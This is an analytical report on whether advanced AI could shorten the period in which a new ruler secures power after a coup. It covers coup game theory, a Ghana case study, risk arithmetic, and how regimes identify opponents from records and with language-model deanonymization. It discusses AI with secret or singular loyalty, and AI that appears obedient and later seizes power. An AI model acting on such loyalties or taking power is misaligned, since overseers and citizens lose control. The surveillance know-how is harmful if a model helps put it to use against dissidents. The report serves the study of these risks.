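# How AI could shorten the time between seizing power and securing it

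## What happens between seizing power and securing it

A seizure of power is the illegal taking of control over a state, either by force or by a leader who removes the limits on an office they already hold. Even after it succeeds, officials may ignore the new rulers' orders, soldiers who stood aside may change their minds, and a strike or a second plot can reverse it months later. The consolidation period is the time from a seizure of power until domestic opponents can no longer realistically reverse it. Political scientists have long studied how new rulers survive this period, mostly in dictatorships and unstable democracies. More recently, some researchers who work on AI have argued that advanced AI could make it much shorter.

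### Two kinds of coup, and when the clock starts

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, an Oxford institute that studies AI strategy, describes two main kinds of coup in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In a military coup, part of the armed forces takes control of the state. Senior officers usually lead it, sending units to occupy important buildings, intimidating anyone likely to object, and declaring victory over the radio. In an executive coup, a sitting leader removes the checks on their own office, typically by filling the courts and the legislature with supporters and changing the law to shift power to the executive.

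A military coup has a date. The consolidation period starts when the plotters displace the old government, and historians can often name the hour.

An executive coup has no such moment. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which he told the 80,000 Hours podcast had been a fairly healthy democracy for about forty years before Hugo Chávez came to power. Removing nearly all the checks then took another ten to twenty years. Observers tend to declare an executive coup only near the end, when the last working check has gone. By then the leader has already done much of what a general who had just seized power would still have to do, because loyalists already sit in the courts and the legislature. The length of the period therefore depends on where one puts the start. It could be two decades if counted from Chávez's arrival in office, but there may have been little left to consolidate once the last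 check was lost. A workable rule is to date the start from when a court ruling, a legislative vote or an election can no longer stop the leader, though people living through it will disagree about the date, perhaps by years.

In both kinds, it is hard to tell when resistance has become hopeless and consolidation is complete. A ruler who looks secure can fall months later. Only failure is clear, because a regime that opponents bring down from within had not finished consolidating. The definition excludes foreign armies, so a ruler can have fully consolidated power at home and still lose a war.

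### Why a small part of an army can win

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh rejected two common pictures of a coup, one as a short battle that the stronger or more skilful side wins, and the other as a kind of violent election in which each officer backs the side they agree with. The book draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and on 300 hours of interviews with people who had taken part in coups.

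The alternative comes from game theory. Soldiers on both sides of a coup belong to the same country and hope to run it, so they have little desire for a civil war. Above all, an officer wants to end up on the winning side, and which side wins depends on what the other officers do. In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, a review of the book, Orbach (2017) notes that most of the Ghanaian officers interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. Self-interest and responsibility for their own soldiers pushed them toward the likely winner.

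Suppose an army has ten battalions, and nine of the ten commanders prefer the existing government. The tenth moves at night, takes the radio station and the presidential palace, and announces that the army has taken over. Each of the nine knows their own opinion but not the opinions of the other eight, and ringing round to ask is dangerous if the new regime turns out to be real. A commander who expects the others to resist can safely resist too, and the coup collapses. A commander who expects them to go along would be fighting alone, and so goes along. Either expectation, once enough people hold it, makes itself true. Game theorists call this a coordination game with two stable equilibria. The nine have the numbers, but the numbers are no use to them without common knowledge: each must know that the others are willing, and know that the others know it. (Singh took much of this from the work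 of Michael Chwe, as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* points out.)

So plotters work on expectations. According to Orbach, the book's original point about radio stations is that plotters who hold one should announce that they have already won and that the people who matter have joined them, rather than argue that their cause is just. The claim has to be believable, and Davidson adds that "the senior generals are with us" works better than "the whole nation has always supported us". Another technique from the book is to call the high command together, state that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait. Anyone who objects then has to be the first to do so, in front of everyone. Generals are better placed than captains to do this, which fits Singh's finding that coups succeed more often the higher the rank of their leaders.

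Seizing power can take very few soldiers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

Orbach, a historian of failed coups, thinks the theory is broadly right but overstated. Seven of the book's eight case studies come from Ghana, and the dataset starts too late to include the coups of interwar Europe, China and Japan. Ideology plays a larger part in Orbach's own cases. On 20 July 1944, the German officers who had tried to kill Hitler told their colleagues that the whole army was with them, and for some hours the claim had an effect. Then Joseph Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive, and even the plotters' supporters began to desert. In an army devoted to Hitler, no claim of victory could sound credible while he lived. In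 Tokyo in February 1936, more than a thousand rebel soldiers held large parts of the city centre, and some undecided officers were leaning their way until the emperor personally ordered the generals to crush the revolt. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters took a major television station and made a broadcast, but President Erdoğan answered through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

Most of this can be fitted into the theory, in which the contest is over which claim of victory officers find believable. Ideology, an emperor's word and a rival broadcast all affect that. Another review, The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, describes a case that is harder to fit. One of the coup attempts Singh himself uses as an example failed when mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters. Some people act on loyalty before they know who is winning, and a plot can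 fail because it runs into a few of them early.

### The next morning

A coup won in this way depends on what people believe about who is in charge. The nine commanders in the example still prefer the old government, and nobody has replaced or disarmed them. The reasoning that led them to accept the coup would also lead them to accept a counter-coup that looked likely enough to succeed. Something close to this happened in the Soviet Union in August 1991. The junta that moved against Mikhail Gorbachev had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's camp, but Yeltsin's people spread the message that the plotters were decrepit old generals whose troops were leaving them. The junta became almost certain that its soldiers would disobey and called off the attack on parliament at the last moment. The coup collapsed soon afterwards.

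On the first day, the silence of people who disapprove helps the plotters, because it makes their victory look complete. From the second day it is a problem for them, because the new ruler cannot tell supporters from people who are waiting for a better moment to resist.

Five tasks remain before the ruler is secure:

1. Identify opponents, most of whom now have good reason to hide their views.
2. Neutralize them, by arrest, exile, dismissal, bribery or fear, before they can act together.
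3. Secure the administration, so that ministries, courts, tax offices and local governments carry out orders. This means winning officials over or finding others who can do their jobs.
4. Secure the security forces, meaning the soldiers, police and intelligence staff who carry out coercion for the government. They can reverse the seizure directly, so this cannot wait long.
5. Detect new organizing. Arresting today's opponents does nothing about next year's, and the ruler has to notice strikes, plots and underground networks while they are still small.

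The tasks interfere with each other. Dismissing officials whose loyalty is in doubt removes people who know how to run the ministries, and every wave of arrests gives more families a grievance. The tasks are all necessary because no one rules alone, a cliché that Rob Wiblin, the host of 80,000 Hours, brought up with Davidson. A dictator needs other people to collect the taxes and hold the guns.

### Ghana, 1972 to 1979

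In the AXRP interview, Davidson gives a Ghanaian coup as an example of one that succeeded and then failed. The military took power, dissatisfaction spread through society until people no longer wanted to cooperate, and the officers handed the country back to a more democratic government. Davidson doesn't say when this happened, and Ghana has had several coups. The junta of 1966 also gave way to civilians, but according to GhanaWeb's *The National Redemption Council Years, 1972-79*, it had set out a plan to do so. The better match is the regime that Colonel Ignatius Acheampong founded with a coup on 13 January 1972. An elected civilian government took over on 24 September 1979.

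Acheampong's officers worked on nearly every task on the list. They first sought popularity by raising the value of the currency and repudiating $90 million of debts to British companies. They put officers in charge of every ministry and state enterprise, and gave junior officers and sergeants leading roles in government departments down to the local level. In October 1975 they restricted the ruling council to a few senior commanders, partly to deal with suspicion inside the armed forces. As discontent grew, they banned independent newspapers, detained journalists, made it an offence to spread rumours, and repeatedly closed the universities.

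In July 1977, after strikes led by a coalition of professionals, the junta published a timetable for a return to civilian rule, according to EAUMF's *March 30, 1978*, a short history of the vote that followed. In March 1978 the junta held a referendum on its preferred outcome, a "union government" of soldiers, police and civilians without political parties. Acheampong expected to lose and ordered officials to move the ballot boxes to regional centres for counting. The electoral commissioner objected, lost his job and went into hiding, and his replacement announced a victory for the government. EAUMF's *April 3, 1978* adds that Acheampong then banned the association of professional bodies, the university teachers' association and the national students' union. The regime jailed as many as 300 opponents.

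By then inflation had reached perhaps 300 percent a year and cocoa production was at half its 1964 peak. In July 1978 Acheampong's fellow officers forced him to resign. His successor, General Frederick Akuffo, promised to hand over to an elected government by July 1979, but the strikes continued. In June 1979, with the handover weeks away, a group of young officers overthrew Akuffo. They let the handover to civilians go ahead that September.

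So Davidson's summary is right in outline, but it treats three sets of officers as one, and the officers who gave up power were not the ones who had promised to. It is hard to say how much non-cooperation achieved by itself, because oil prices and ageing cocoa trees would have hurt any government. Still, Acheampong held power for six and a half years without reaching the end of the consolidation period. Orbach reports Singh's view that civilians hardly matter during a coup unless they can influence officers. In Ghana, civilians mattered a good deal in the years after the coup, because the soldiers could not run the country without them.

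### How long rulers stay exposed

Acheampong's fall was typical in that his colleagues removed him. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, about two thirds, and popular uprisings removed 32. Svolik calls autocrats "contested" while their allies can credibly threaten to depose them, and "established" once the allies no longer can. The "consolidation period" in this report is roughly the transition from contested to established, although Svolik's distinction concerns allies more than the public. The transition tends to be slow because an open grab for more power can provoke the coup the ruler fears. Many autocrats fall before they complete it.

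Jun Koga Sudduth (2017) found that dictators tend to purge rivals when the danger of a coup is low, rather than when it is greatest. For rulers who came in by coup, this often means soon after the takeover, while potential rivals are still disorganized. A new ruler therefore has good reason to purge early, when they know least about who their enemies are.

There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but Davidson and colleagues note that they have been rare in mature democracies, so this baseline comes mostly from other countries. Davidson argues that soldiers in the United States are loyal to the Constitution and expect other soldiers to be as well, which makes the first shift in expectations very hard to bring about. There is little historical evidence about how long consolidation would take in a country like that, but it would probably take longer than it did in Ghana.

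### Terms for AI

Transformative AI means AI that can do most of the work people do, including the work of officials and, through robots, of soldiers. The closest term in Davidson and colleagues is "advanced AI", which sets a higher bar in some fields because it must surpass top human experts in the skills that matter for seizing power, such as weapons design, political strategy and hacking.

Three further terms describe how a small group might come to control such systems. An AI system has singular loyalty if it openly obeys one person or small group above the law. It has secret loyalty if it appears to serve its institution but actually serves someone else. Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable systems. Someone could have any one of these without the others. For example, a president might have the singular loyalty of an automated civil service while the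 opposition used equally capable AI, and a company executive might plant secret loyalties in systems that the whole country uses.

Acheampong needed lawyers, teachers and civil servants to keep Ghana running, but he could not make them cooperate. Davidson suggests that a ruler with sufficiently powerful AI could replace them.

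## The argument that AI would shorten the period, and its arithmetic

Davidson's suggestion that AI could replace people who refuse to cooperate is at the centre of the argument for a shorter consolidation period. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. New rulers are vulnerable because they need the work of many people, who can refuse to do it.
2. Transformative AI could do that work instead.
3. A ruler could copy and deploy AI faster than anyone can recruit people or win them over.
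4. So the period in which opponents can still remove a new ruler would shrink.

Several authors accept the first three steps. The fourth is harder to find in print, because most of them focus more on whether AI would make it easier to seize power or make a regime permanent.

### The premises and who holds them

The first premise, that no one rules alone, is an old idea in political science. Davidson and colleagues accept it, as do MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), who stress in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a dictator's supporters can also abandon or overthrow their leader.

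*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways security forces limit a government. The forces as a whole can overthrow it, or let others do so, if it antagonizes them or does too much harm to the part of the population they come from. Individual soldiers and police officers can also refuse particular orders. Forces that might stand aside are probably the worse problem for a new ruler, because a unit that plans to do nothing looks just like a loyal one until it is called on to act. The paper adds that even tax collection works mainly because most people pay without anyone forcing them.

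The second premise depends on how capable the AI is, and everyone who holds it is thinking of systems that can replace people in most jobs. A ruler with such systems would also no longer need to persuade people to cooperate. Davidson told AXRP that leaders who rely on people have to give them an ideology or a justification to rally behind, which keeps the leaders from grabbing power too brazenly. Rose Hadshar, one of Davidson's co-authors, makes a similar point in *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs about 1.5 million, and anyone running something that large has to persuade the staff that the work is good, or at least acceptable.

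A post on the forum LessWrong with the same title, *Extreme power concentration*, connects this to Singh's account of coups, arguing that loyal AI agents would let a leader skip the work of changing what soldiers and officials expect of one another. The post assumes that developers have more or less solved the problem of making AI do what its operators want, which its author admits is a lot to assume. The second premise needs some version of this assumption, because a ruler gains little by replacing disobedient officials with AI that also disobeys. Davidson and colleagues think a coup using AI that only seemed obedient could still succeed for a while, until the AI seized power for itself.

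A ruler might not have to replace everyone. When Ghana's professionals went on strike in 1977, they had leverage because nobody else could do their jobs. If they had known that the government could replace them within a week, many might have stayed at work. A believable threat of replacement could therefore have much of the effect that the second premise attributes to replacement itself.

The third premise concerns speed. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human expertise takes years to train and cannot be copied directly, whereas an operator can duplicate an AI system for the price of the computing power and quickly retrain it for a new task. They expect that governments could use AI to put new regulations into effect almost instantly. Davidson and colleagues estimate that if AI systems needed no more computation than a human brain by 2030, a leading AI project could run one to ten billion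 copies. Because the copies would not sleep or take weekends off, they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. Each might also do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day.

These figures cover cognitive work. Physical work needs robots, which have to be built. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a $100,000 humanoid robot working around the clock in a job that now pays $50,000 a year could earn back its price in under six months. Robot owners who reinvested everything could then double their stock about twice a year, or faster with outside money. That would be extraordinary growth for any industry, but it is very slow compared with copying software. At two doublings a year, 10,000 robots would become 640,000 in three years.

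A ruler who has an AI system would also need time to get it running a tax office. Someone has to connect it to the records, give it authority to make payments, and get the rest of the government to accept its decisions. Davidson and colleagues themselves say that full automation won't be immediate. So the third premise is more convincing where a ministry already runs on software than where the ruler would have to start with paper files and a hostile staff.

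### Easier, faster or longer-lasting

AI could make seizing power easier, so that it takes fewer helpers or succeeds more often. It could also make consolidation faster, and it could make the regime last longer once it is secure, with lock-in as the extreme case. These three effects are separate, but people often treat arguments for one as arguments for another.

How easy power is to seize, how long it takes to secure and how long it then lasts can vary separately. Ghana's 1981 coup needed few people, but that doesn't show how long the new rulers took to become secure. Davidson told AXRP that a plotter might need only a tenth of a country's military AI, as long as the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. That would make power easier to seize, but the other nine tenths would still be there afterwards, and whoever got control of them could use them against the new ruler. A ruler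 might also take fifteen years to automate the state and then be impossible to remove for centuries.

Most of the published argument is about how AI could make power easy to hold and permanent. Davidson and colleagues write that coup leaders could stay in power indefinitely by having AI systems preserve their goals. Hadshar argues that strikes and uprisings would not work once AI did all economic and military work, and that a government run by AI could carry on a dictator's values after the dictator's death. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a regime that saves a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keeps replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing influence gradually, without a coup and without anyone having to plan it.

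How fast a new ruler could consolidate power stays mostly implicit in all of this. The argument about permanence partly answers the question, because if a fully automated state needs nobody's cooperation, consolidation ends at the latest when the automation is complete. But that date is also unknown. Hadshar warns that there might be "a long path" between seizing one institution and making all the important decisions about the future, though this refers to decisions for the whole world, while the consolidation period concerns a single country.

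Davidson told AXRP that once everyone in society recognizes the new order, "that's the hard work done", and the rest is a matter of filling in details. If so, consolidation is already short, and AI could shorten it only a little. But Davidson's own example of a Ghanaian coup that later came undone implies that much of the hard work was still to come. The argument that AI would shorten the period depends on much of the work remaining at that stage, and Acheampong's six and a half insecure years support this.

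### The slowest task sets the date

If AI sped up some of the tasks of consolidation, how much it shortened the whole period would depend on which tasks they were. In project management, the critical path is the chain of tasks that determines the earliest date a project can finish. Speeding up tasks off that path does not bring the date forward.

Here is an invented example, with four tasks that start on the same day and run in parallel. (It leaves out arresting and buying off opponents, to keep the sums short.)

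| Task | Without AI | First three tasks ten times faster | Security forces also faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying opponents | 6 months | 0.6 months | 0.6 months |
| Building a monitoring system | 18 months | 1.8 months | 1.8 months |
| Securing officials | 24 months | 2.4 months | 2.4 months |
| Securing the security forces | 36 months | 36 months | 12 months |
| **Whole period** | **36 months** | **36 months** | **12 months** |

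In the third column, the ruler has a list of opponents within three weeks and a working civil service within three months, but is secure no sooner than before, because the army could still reverse the seizure at any time in the first three years. Only faster progress with the security forces would shorten the total. If AI also cut that task to one month, the civil service would become the slowest part and the period would be 2.4 months.

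MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the same effect for society as a whole. They write that when technology speeds up tenfold, it is as if everything that can't speed up had slowed down. They compare it to a century of normal technological progress in which people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Their main examples of things that are hard to speed up are human learning, human relationships and institutions that run on fixed schedules. A new ruler would have to deal with many of these. If army commanders trust a regime only after it has paid their soldiers on time for a year, faster technology can't shorten that wait.

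Real tasks are not fully parallel, so speeding up a task other than the slowest can save some time. A ruler who needs to know which officers are disloyal before replacing them must finish the first task, identifying opponents, before starting the fourth. The example then takes 42 months (6 plus 36), and identifying opponents ten times faster saves more than five months. The saving cannot exceed the time the slow task would otherwise spend waiting to start.

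### What a shorter period is worth to a ruler

A long consolidation period is dangerous for a ruler because the risk of removal builds up month by month. Suppose a new ruler has a 2.5 percent chance of losing power in any given month. The chance of staying in power for sixty months is then 0.975^60, or about 22 percent, which leaves about a 78 percent chance that opponents remove the ruler within five years.

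With time cut into ever smaller slices instead of months, the calculation becomes

P = 1 − exp(−hT)

where P is the chance that opponents reverse the seizure before the ruler is secure, T is the length of the consolidation period, and h is the reversal rate, meaning the chance per unit of time that a new ruler is removed. With h at 0.3 a year, a five-year period gives a P of about 78 percent and a six-month period about 14 percent. (A rate of 0.3 a year means about a 26 percent chance of removal in the first year, slightly below 30 percent, because a ruler can only fall once.)

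The value of 0.3 is illustrative and does not come from data, but it isn't absurd. At that rate, a ruler who never became secure would last three years and four months on average, and about one in seven would last at least as long as Acheampong did.

In the critical-path example, the 36-month period gives opponents a 59 percent chance of removing the ruler. Speeding up the first three tasks leaves it at 59 percent, while cutting the work on the security forces to 12 months lowers it to 26 percent. These figures somewhat understate the benefit of speeding up the first three tasks, because they assume that the reversal rate, h, stays constant. A working monitoring system might stop some plots even while the army remained unreliable. If it halved h from the day it was ready, opponents would have a 49 percent chance over the three years with monitoring in place after 18 months, and a 38 percent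 chance with it in place after 1.8 months. The period would last 36 months in both cases, so AI could make a new ruler safer without shortening consolidation.

The reversal rate may also be highest right after the seizure, which can reduce the benefit of shortening the period. Suppose the chance of removal over five years is still 78 percent, but half of the accumulated risk (half of hT, in the formula) falls in the first six months. A ruler who became secure after six months would still face a 53 percent chance of removal, compared with 14 percent if the risk were even. Which figure is closer depends on why the early months are so dangerous. If the danger comes from unfinished tasks, finishing them sooner also ends the danger sooner, and the benefit of speed is nearly as large as in the simple formula. If it comes from public anger in the first weeks, using AI to finish the tasks faster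 might do little to reduce it.

### Why a deadline might make opponents hurry

The reversal rate could well depend on how long people expect the period to last, which the arithmetic so far leaves out. People who think they have six months to remove a usurper may decide to act immediately, even if they could wait for a better moment with five years.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) presents a similar theory about wars between states. It considers two sides, one of which is strong now but will soon be weaker. The other side could try to keep the peace by promising the stronger one as much as it could secure by fighting. But once the balance has shifted, the side that made the promise will want to break it, and if the shift is large and fast enough, it is certain to do so. The stronger side foresees this, so it fights before it weakens.

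In a seizure of power, the opponents are the side that is strong for now, since they can still bring the ruler down. The ruler may promise the judges their posts and the officers an amnesty, but nobody could enforce those promises against a ruler with an automated army. The faster AI would make the ruler secure, the less the opponents can rely on these promises and the stronger their case for acting at once. This is an analogy, and it treats the opponents as a single side that can decide to act. *Monopolizing Violence and Consolidating Power* (Powell 2013) is closer to the situation. It examines how fast governments in weak states try to disarm an armed opposition, and when that leads to fighting. But opponents of a new ruler may have no weapons and no common leadership.

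Since P depends only on h multiplied by T, the objection holds only if the reversal rate rises by the same factor as the period shrinks. If the period is one tenth as long, the rate must rise tenfold to give opponents the same overall chance.

| Consolidation period | Reversal rate | Chance of reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.3 a year | 78% |
| 6 months | 0.3 a year | 14% |
| 6 months | 0.9 a year | 36% |
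| 6 months | 3 a year | 78% |

So if the deadline tripled the reversal rate, the ruler would still be much better off than with a five-year period. To cancel the gain, the rate would have to reach 3 a year, or about a 22 percent chance of removal every month. Rates that high do occur for short periods, as when the Soviet junta of August 1991 collapsed within days, but they would be harder to sustain for six months. A deadline might help opponents agree on when to act, but Singh's officers still wouldn't know whether the others would join in, and they would have less time to find out. Opponents would also have to know that there was a deadline, and a ruler would have good reason to hide how far the automation had got.

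A ruler worried about provoking resistance could also choose to move more slowly than AI allowed. Davidson expects that a president with a loyal robot army would avoid using more force than necessary, because it helps if people still see the government as legitimate. But having a faster option could hurt the ruler even if it went unused, because opponents may not believe the ruler will hold back. If they think the ruler could secure power in six months, some of them will act as if that process had already begun.

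## Finding likely opponents in state and commercial records

In the invented example, a new ruler took six months to identify opponents. In real cases, this has taken from a day to several years, depending mostly on what records the rulers held beforehand.

The fastest example comes from Turkey. On 16 July 2016, the day after part of the army tried to overthrow President Erdoğan, the council that administers the judiciary listed 2,745 judges and prosecutors for suspension. According to Human Rights Watch's *Turkey* (2016), police began making arrests that day, and 1,684 judges and prosecutors were in jail by 27 July. The government was defending power it already had, but anyone who seizes power also has to identify and remove likely opponents. The council's deputy head told reporters that an investigation had been running for two years, so officials had probably compiled most of the names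 before the coup attempt. A leader planning an executive coup could also compile names in advance, while plotters outside the government would have to do most of this work after they had won.

To compile and use such a list, someone has to obtain the records, link them to particular people, infer those people's views and contacts, rank the people, and act on the result. AI can speed up the linking, inference and ranking much more than the first and last steps.

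### Obtaining the records

A sitting government may only have to ask for the data it needs to find likely opponents. After the coup attempt, Rear Admiral Cihat Yaycı ran a Turkish navy unit that looked for officers linked to the religious movement of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric whom the government blamed for the plot. *Algorithmic persecution in Turkey's post-coup crackdown* (Turkut and Yıldız, 2021) describes how the unit gathered data from 16 ministries and 25 other public bodies. Yaycı said that a written request was enough. The unit received 19 million lines of banking data and processed call and internet records for about a million phone numbers, although it had no legal power to collect any of this.

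The Taliban inherited personal data on Afghans when they took Kabul on 15 August 2021. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* examined six systems, including the national identity card database and the payrolls of judges and intelligence staff. Many held fingerprints, iris scans, home addresses and the names of relatives. One US military system contained records of at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan.

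Accounts differ on how much of this data the Taliban could use. A former official told a journalist that the Taliban had access to the payroll system for the army and police. A former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that ministry staff had lost access to that system a week before Kabul fell, and that the staff believed the US government had taken the servers out of the country. Captured databases can also depend on the cooperation of the people who maintain them. The Taliban detained two senior employees of a company that maintained one of the systems, to make the company keep supporting it, but the company refused.

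In Myanmar, where the army seized power on 1 February 2021, a foreign company held much of the useful data. The Norwegian operator Telenor had more than 18 million customers there. It gave the junta data on at least 1,253 phone numbers, according to Open Society Justice Initiative's *Justice and Accountability Initiative v. Telenor ASA*. Open Society Justice Initiative supports a lawsuit over this, which a Swedish association filed in Norway on 8 April 2026. Telenor says it had no real choice, according to Hallam's *Telenor faces lawsuit for giving Myanmar junta customer data* (2026). Telenor left the country in March 2022 by selling its subsidiary. *Myanmar customers sue Telenor for sharing private data with military*, by SOMO, a Dutch group that also backs the suit, says the sale gave all the customer data and the surveillance equipment to a company linked to the military. The junta would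 then have had little need to send requests for data.

Clerks once had to find and copy paper files, but electronic records made that quick long before modern AI. The remaining obstacles were legal objections, missing passwords and technicians who wouldn't help. A capable AI system could probably learn to run an unfamiliar database without its makers, which would make uncooperative technicians less of an obstacle, but it couldn't bring back servers that had left the country.

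### How far the United States has joined up its records

Democracies usually keep records about citizens in separate agencies, partly by law and partly because nobody has connected them. In the United States the separation has weakened since 20 March 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order against "information silos". Its stated purpose is to find waste and fraud. Under the order, agency heads must give designated federal officials full access to unclassified records and share those records between agencies. The order also calls for data from state programmes that receive federal money.

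Courts have allowed some data transfers and blocked others. On 6 June 2025 the Supreme Court allowed staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, to see Social Security records while a lawsuit over their access continued. On 21 November 2025 a federal judge in Washington blocked a policy under which the tax authority had been giving taxpayers' addresses to immigration enforcement.

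The government can also buy data it doesn't collect itself. A report to the Director of National Intelligence, declassified in June 2023, found that intelligence agencies were buying large amounts of commercial data about people and had no full account of what they had bought. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get someone's location history from a phone company, but the Defense Intelligence Agency has said it doesn't need one to buy location data from a broker.

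Private companies also run some of the monitoring. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in six countries, including the American company FlockSafety's network of licence-plate readers, which has spread to more than 6,000 cities. Informal sharing arrangements let federal agencies get round state laws that restrict the data. Police must log a reason for each search, but investigators found that the reasons were often too vague for an audit to catch misuse.

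These systems would save time for someone who seized power in Washington, although they mostly serve ordinary purposes and none is a list of opponents. A law that keeps two databases apart protects people only while officials obey the courts. Incompatible formats would delay even a ruler who ignored the courts, but consolidating the databases removes that delay.

### Linking records to people

A bank account, a phone number and a photograph of a protester are much more useful to a persecutor once someone has linked them to the same person. Clerks used to do this by comparing names, birth dates and fathers' names. Software now makes the simple matches, and AI can make harder ones, such as those involving misspelt names, scanned handwriting and faces.

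Governments can be worse at finding people in records than one might expect. In August 2025, US immigration officials asked the tax authority for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. It matched around 47,000, less than 4 percent.

In Myanmar, linking records took years. When the army seized power, information about the population was scattered across paper archives full of errors and duplicates. Frontier Myanmar's *Electronic oppression* (2025) reports that the junta began compiling a central database in 2022, partly by registering people's biometrics. By 2023, officials were checking travellers against it at passport offices and airports. Police began using it at highway checkpoints in March 2025, four years after the coup.

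Accounts differ on how much AI the system uses. Human Rights Myanmar's *Privacy violations and discrimination in Myanmar* says the system was deployed in March 2024 and combines AI with facial recognition, but sources told Frontier Myanmar that officials were checking personal details by hand. If the sources are right, better AI might have cut the time spent turning paper into usable records, but people would still have had to come in and give their fingerprints.

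Some people had also put false information into the records years earlier. A former deputy commander in the Afghan armed forces told Human Rights Watch that he had registered for his identity card as a farmer because he expected the Taliban to get the data one day. Five judges had hidden their profession too. A false entry protects someone against a search of one database, but much less against a system that compares identity card records with the court payroll.

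The best-documented linking errors come from Turkey, where prosecutors treated use of a messaging app called ByLock as proof of belonging to the Gülen movement. The app ran from March 2014 to February 2016, closing five months before the coup attempt. Turkut and Yıldız (2024), in *ByLock Prosecutions and the Right to Fair Trial in Turkey*, write that the national intelligence agency has never fully explained how it obtained data from the app's servers. Officials then had to work out which phones, and so which people, had connected to those servers.

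Hürriyet Daily News' *Prosecutors working on new 'ByLock list' of 129,000 Turkish state personnel* says the first two lists of ByLock users named around 50,000 people and a third, in December 2016, named 129,000. A year later the authorities had identified about 215,000 users. Then the Ankara prosecutor's office announced that 11,480 of the phone numbers, about 5 percent of the total, had reached ByLock only because a different app had redirected them there without their owners' knowledge. Reuters' *Turkey to review 11,480 cases linked to app used by coup suspects* (2017) says the authorities had investigated more than 23,000 of the listed users, while the German broadcaster DW says they had detained about that many. The prosecutor said he would ask for the release of nearly 1,000 people unless there was other evidence against them.

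The 5 percent covers only one kind of mistake, and only the cases prosecutors admitted. Turkut and Yıldız found that almost all the police reports sent to courts showed people sending messages or adding contacts when they were not logged in. An AI system checking the connection data for inconsistencies might have found the redirected phones within days, but only if someone in the government had wanted to find them.

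Matching an anonymous account to a real person could once take an investigator hours. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka et al., 2026) tested whether language models could do it in bulk. In one experiment, the researchers took accounts on the technology forum Hacker News that their owners had linked to their professional profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and had the models try to restore the match. Another experiment split a single Reddit user's history in two and tested whether the models could tell that both halves came from the same person. The models noted what each text revealed about its author, searched for similar profiles and compared the best candidates.

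At its best, the method found 68 percent of the true matches, and 90 percent of the matches it proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none at that level of accuracy. People who once made their identities public may also be careless about smaller details, so the results probably overstate the danger to a dissident who has been hiding from the start. But a new ruler could apply the method to posts written many years earlier, when fewer people had a reason to be careful.

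### Inferring views and contacts

Opponents tend to hide their views, so investigators look for signs of them. In July 2016, Turkish prosecutors asked judges which schools they had attended, where they had lived as students and whom they had supported in an election to the judicial council. A lawyer who had defended people before martial law courts around the 1980 coup told Human Rights Watch that he had never seen such abstract charges.

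Yaycı's unit scored people on signs of this kind, using an Excel spreadsheet that covered at least 810,000 people. The system was known as the FETÖ-Meter, after the government's name for the Gülen movement. An officer received 4 points for using or downloading ByLock, 3 for donating to an organization that the government had since closed, and between 0.5 and 2 if a relative had used ByLock. Marrying after a very short engagement added a few hundredths of a point.

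Until recently, a ruler looking for likely opponents needed people to read any text that a spreadsheet couldn't reduce to a number. If the ruler wanted to check 500 posts from each of a million people, reading them at a minute a post would take more than 4,000 analysts a full year. Language models could do it in days with enough computing power, and they would handle sarcasm, slang or a complaint that names nobody better than a keyword search. They could also use the posts to map people's contacts. Prosecutors in Turkey used the content of messages on the ByLock app to identify supposed Gülen followers who had never had the app, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

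The United States has already tried something similar with foreign students. In March 2025 the news site Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, looking for apparent supporters of Hamas. At a trial that July, a Homeland Security official described a more manual process in that department, in which analysts had worked through more than 5,000 names, most of them from a website run by an anonymous private group, and had written reports on at most about 200 people. On 30 September 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech.

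A government that doesn't mind detaining some of the wrong people can often identify likely opponents from their past behaviour. Sania and colleagues describe Sfera, a facial recognition system that the Moscow metro introduced as a way to pay fares. Police used it in 2022 to detain 141 people over protests. Many residents who had protested before also reported being arrested shortly before major holidays, when no new protest had begun. In Xinjiang, the police system used simple rules to select people for detention, even though the cameras that supplied its data used advanced image recognition.

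*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that inferring who opposes a regime gets less accurate once people know it is happening, because they stop using the words and routes that mark them out. A model trained on frightened people's behavior therefore learns mostly from pretense. This seems right for monitoring that lasts years. It is less of an obstacle in the first weeks after a seizure of power, because the new ruler can search records made before anyone had a reason to pretend.

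### Ranking people when opponents are rare

The FETÖ-Meter sorted officers into four groups by score. Those with less than 1 point were to stay under observation, and those with 1 to 2 points faced a thorough investigation. A score between 2 and 3 meant suspension or dismissal, and 3 or more meant certain dismissal. The journalist who published the scorecard wrote that it was almost impossible to score zero.

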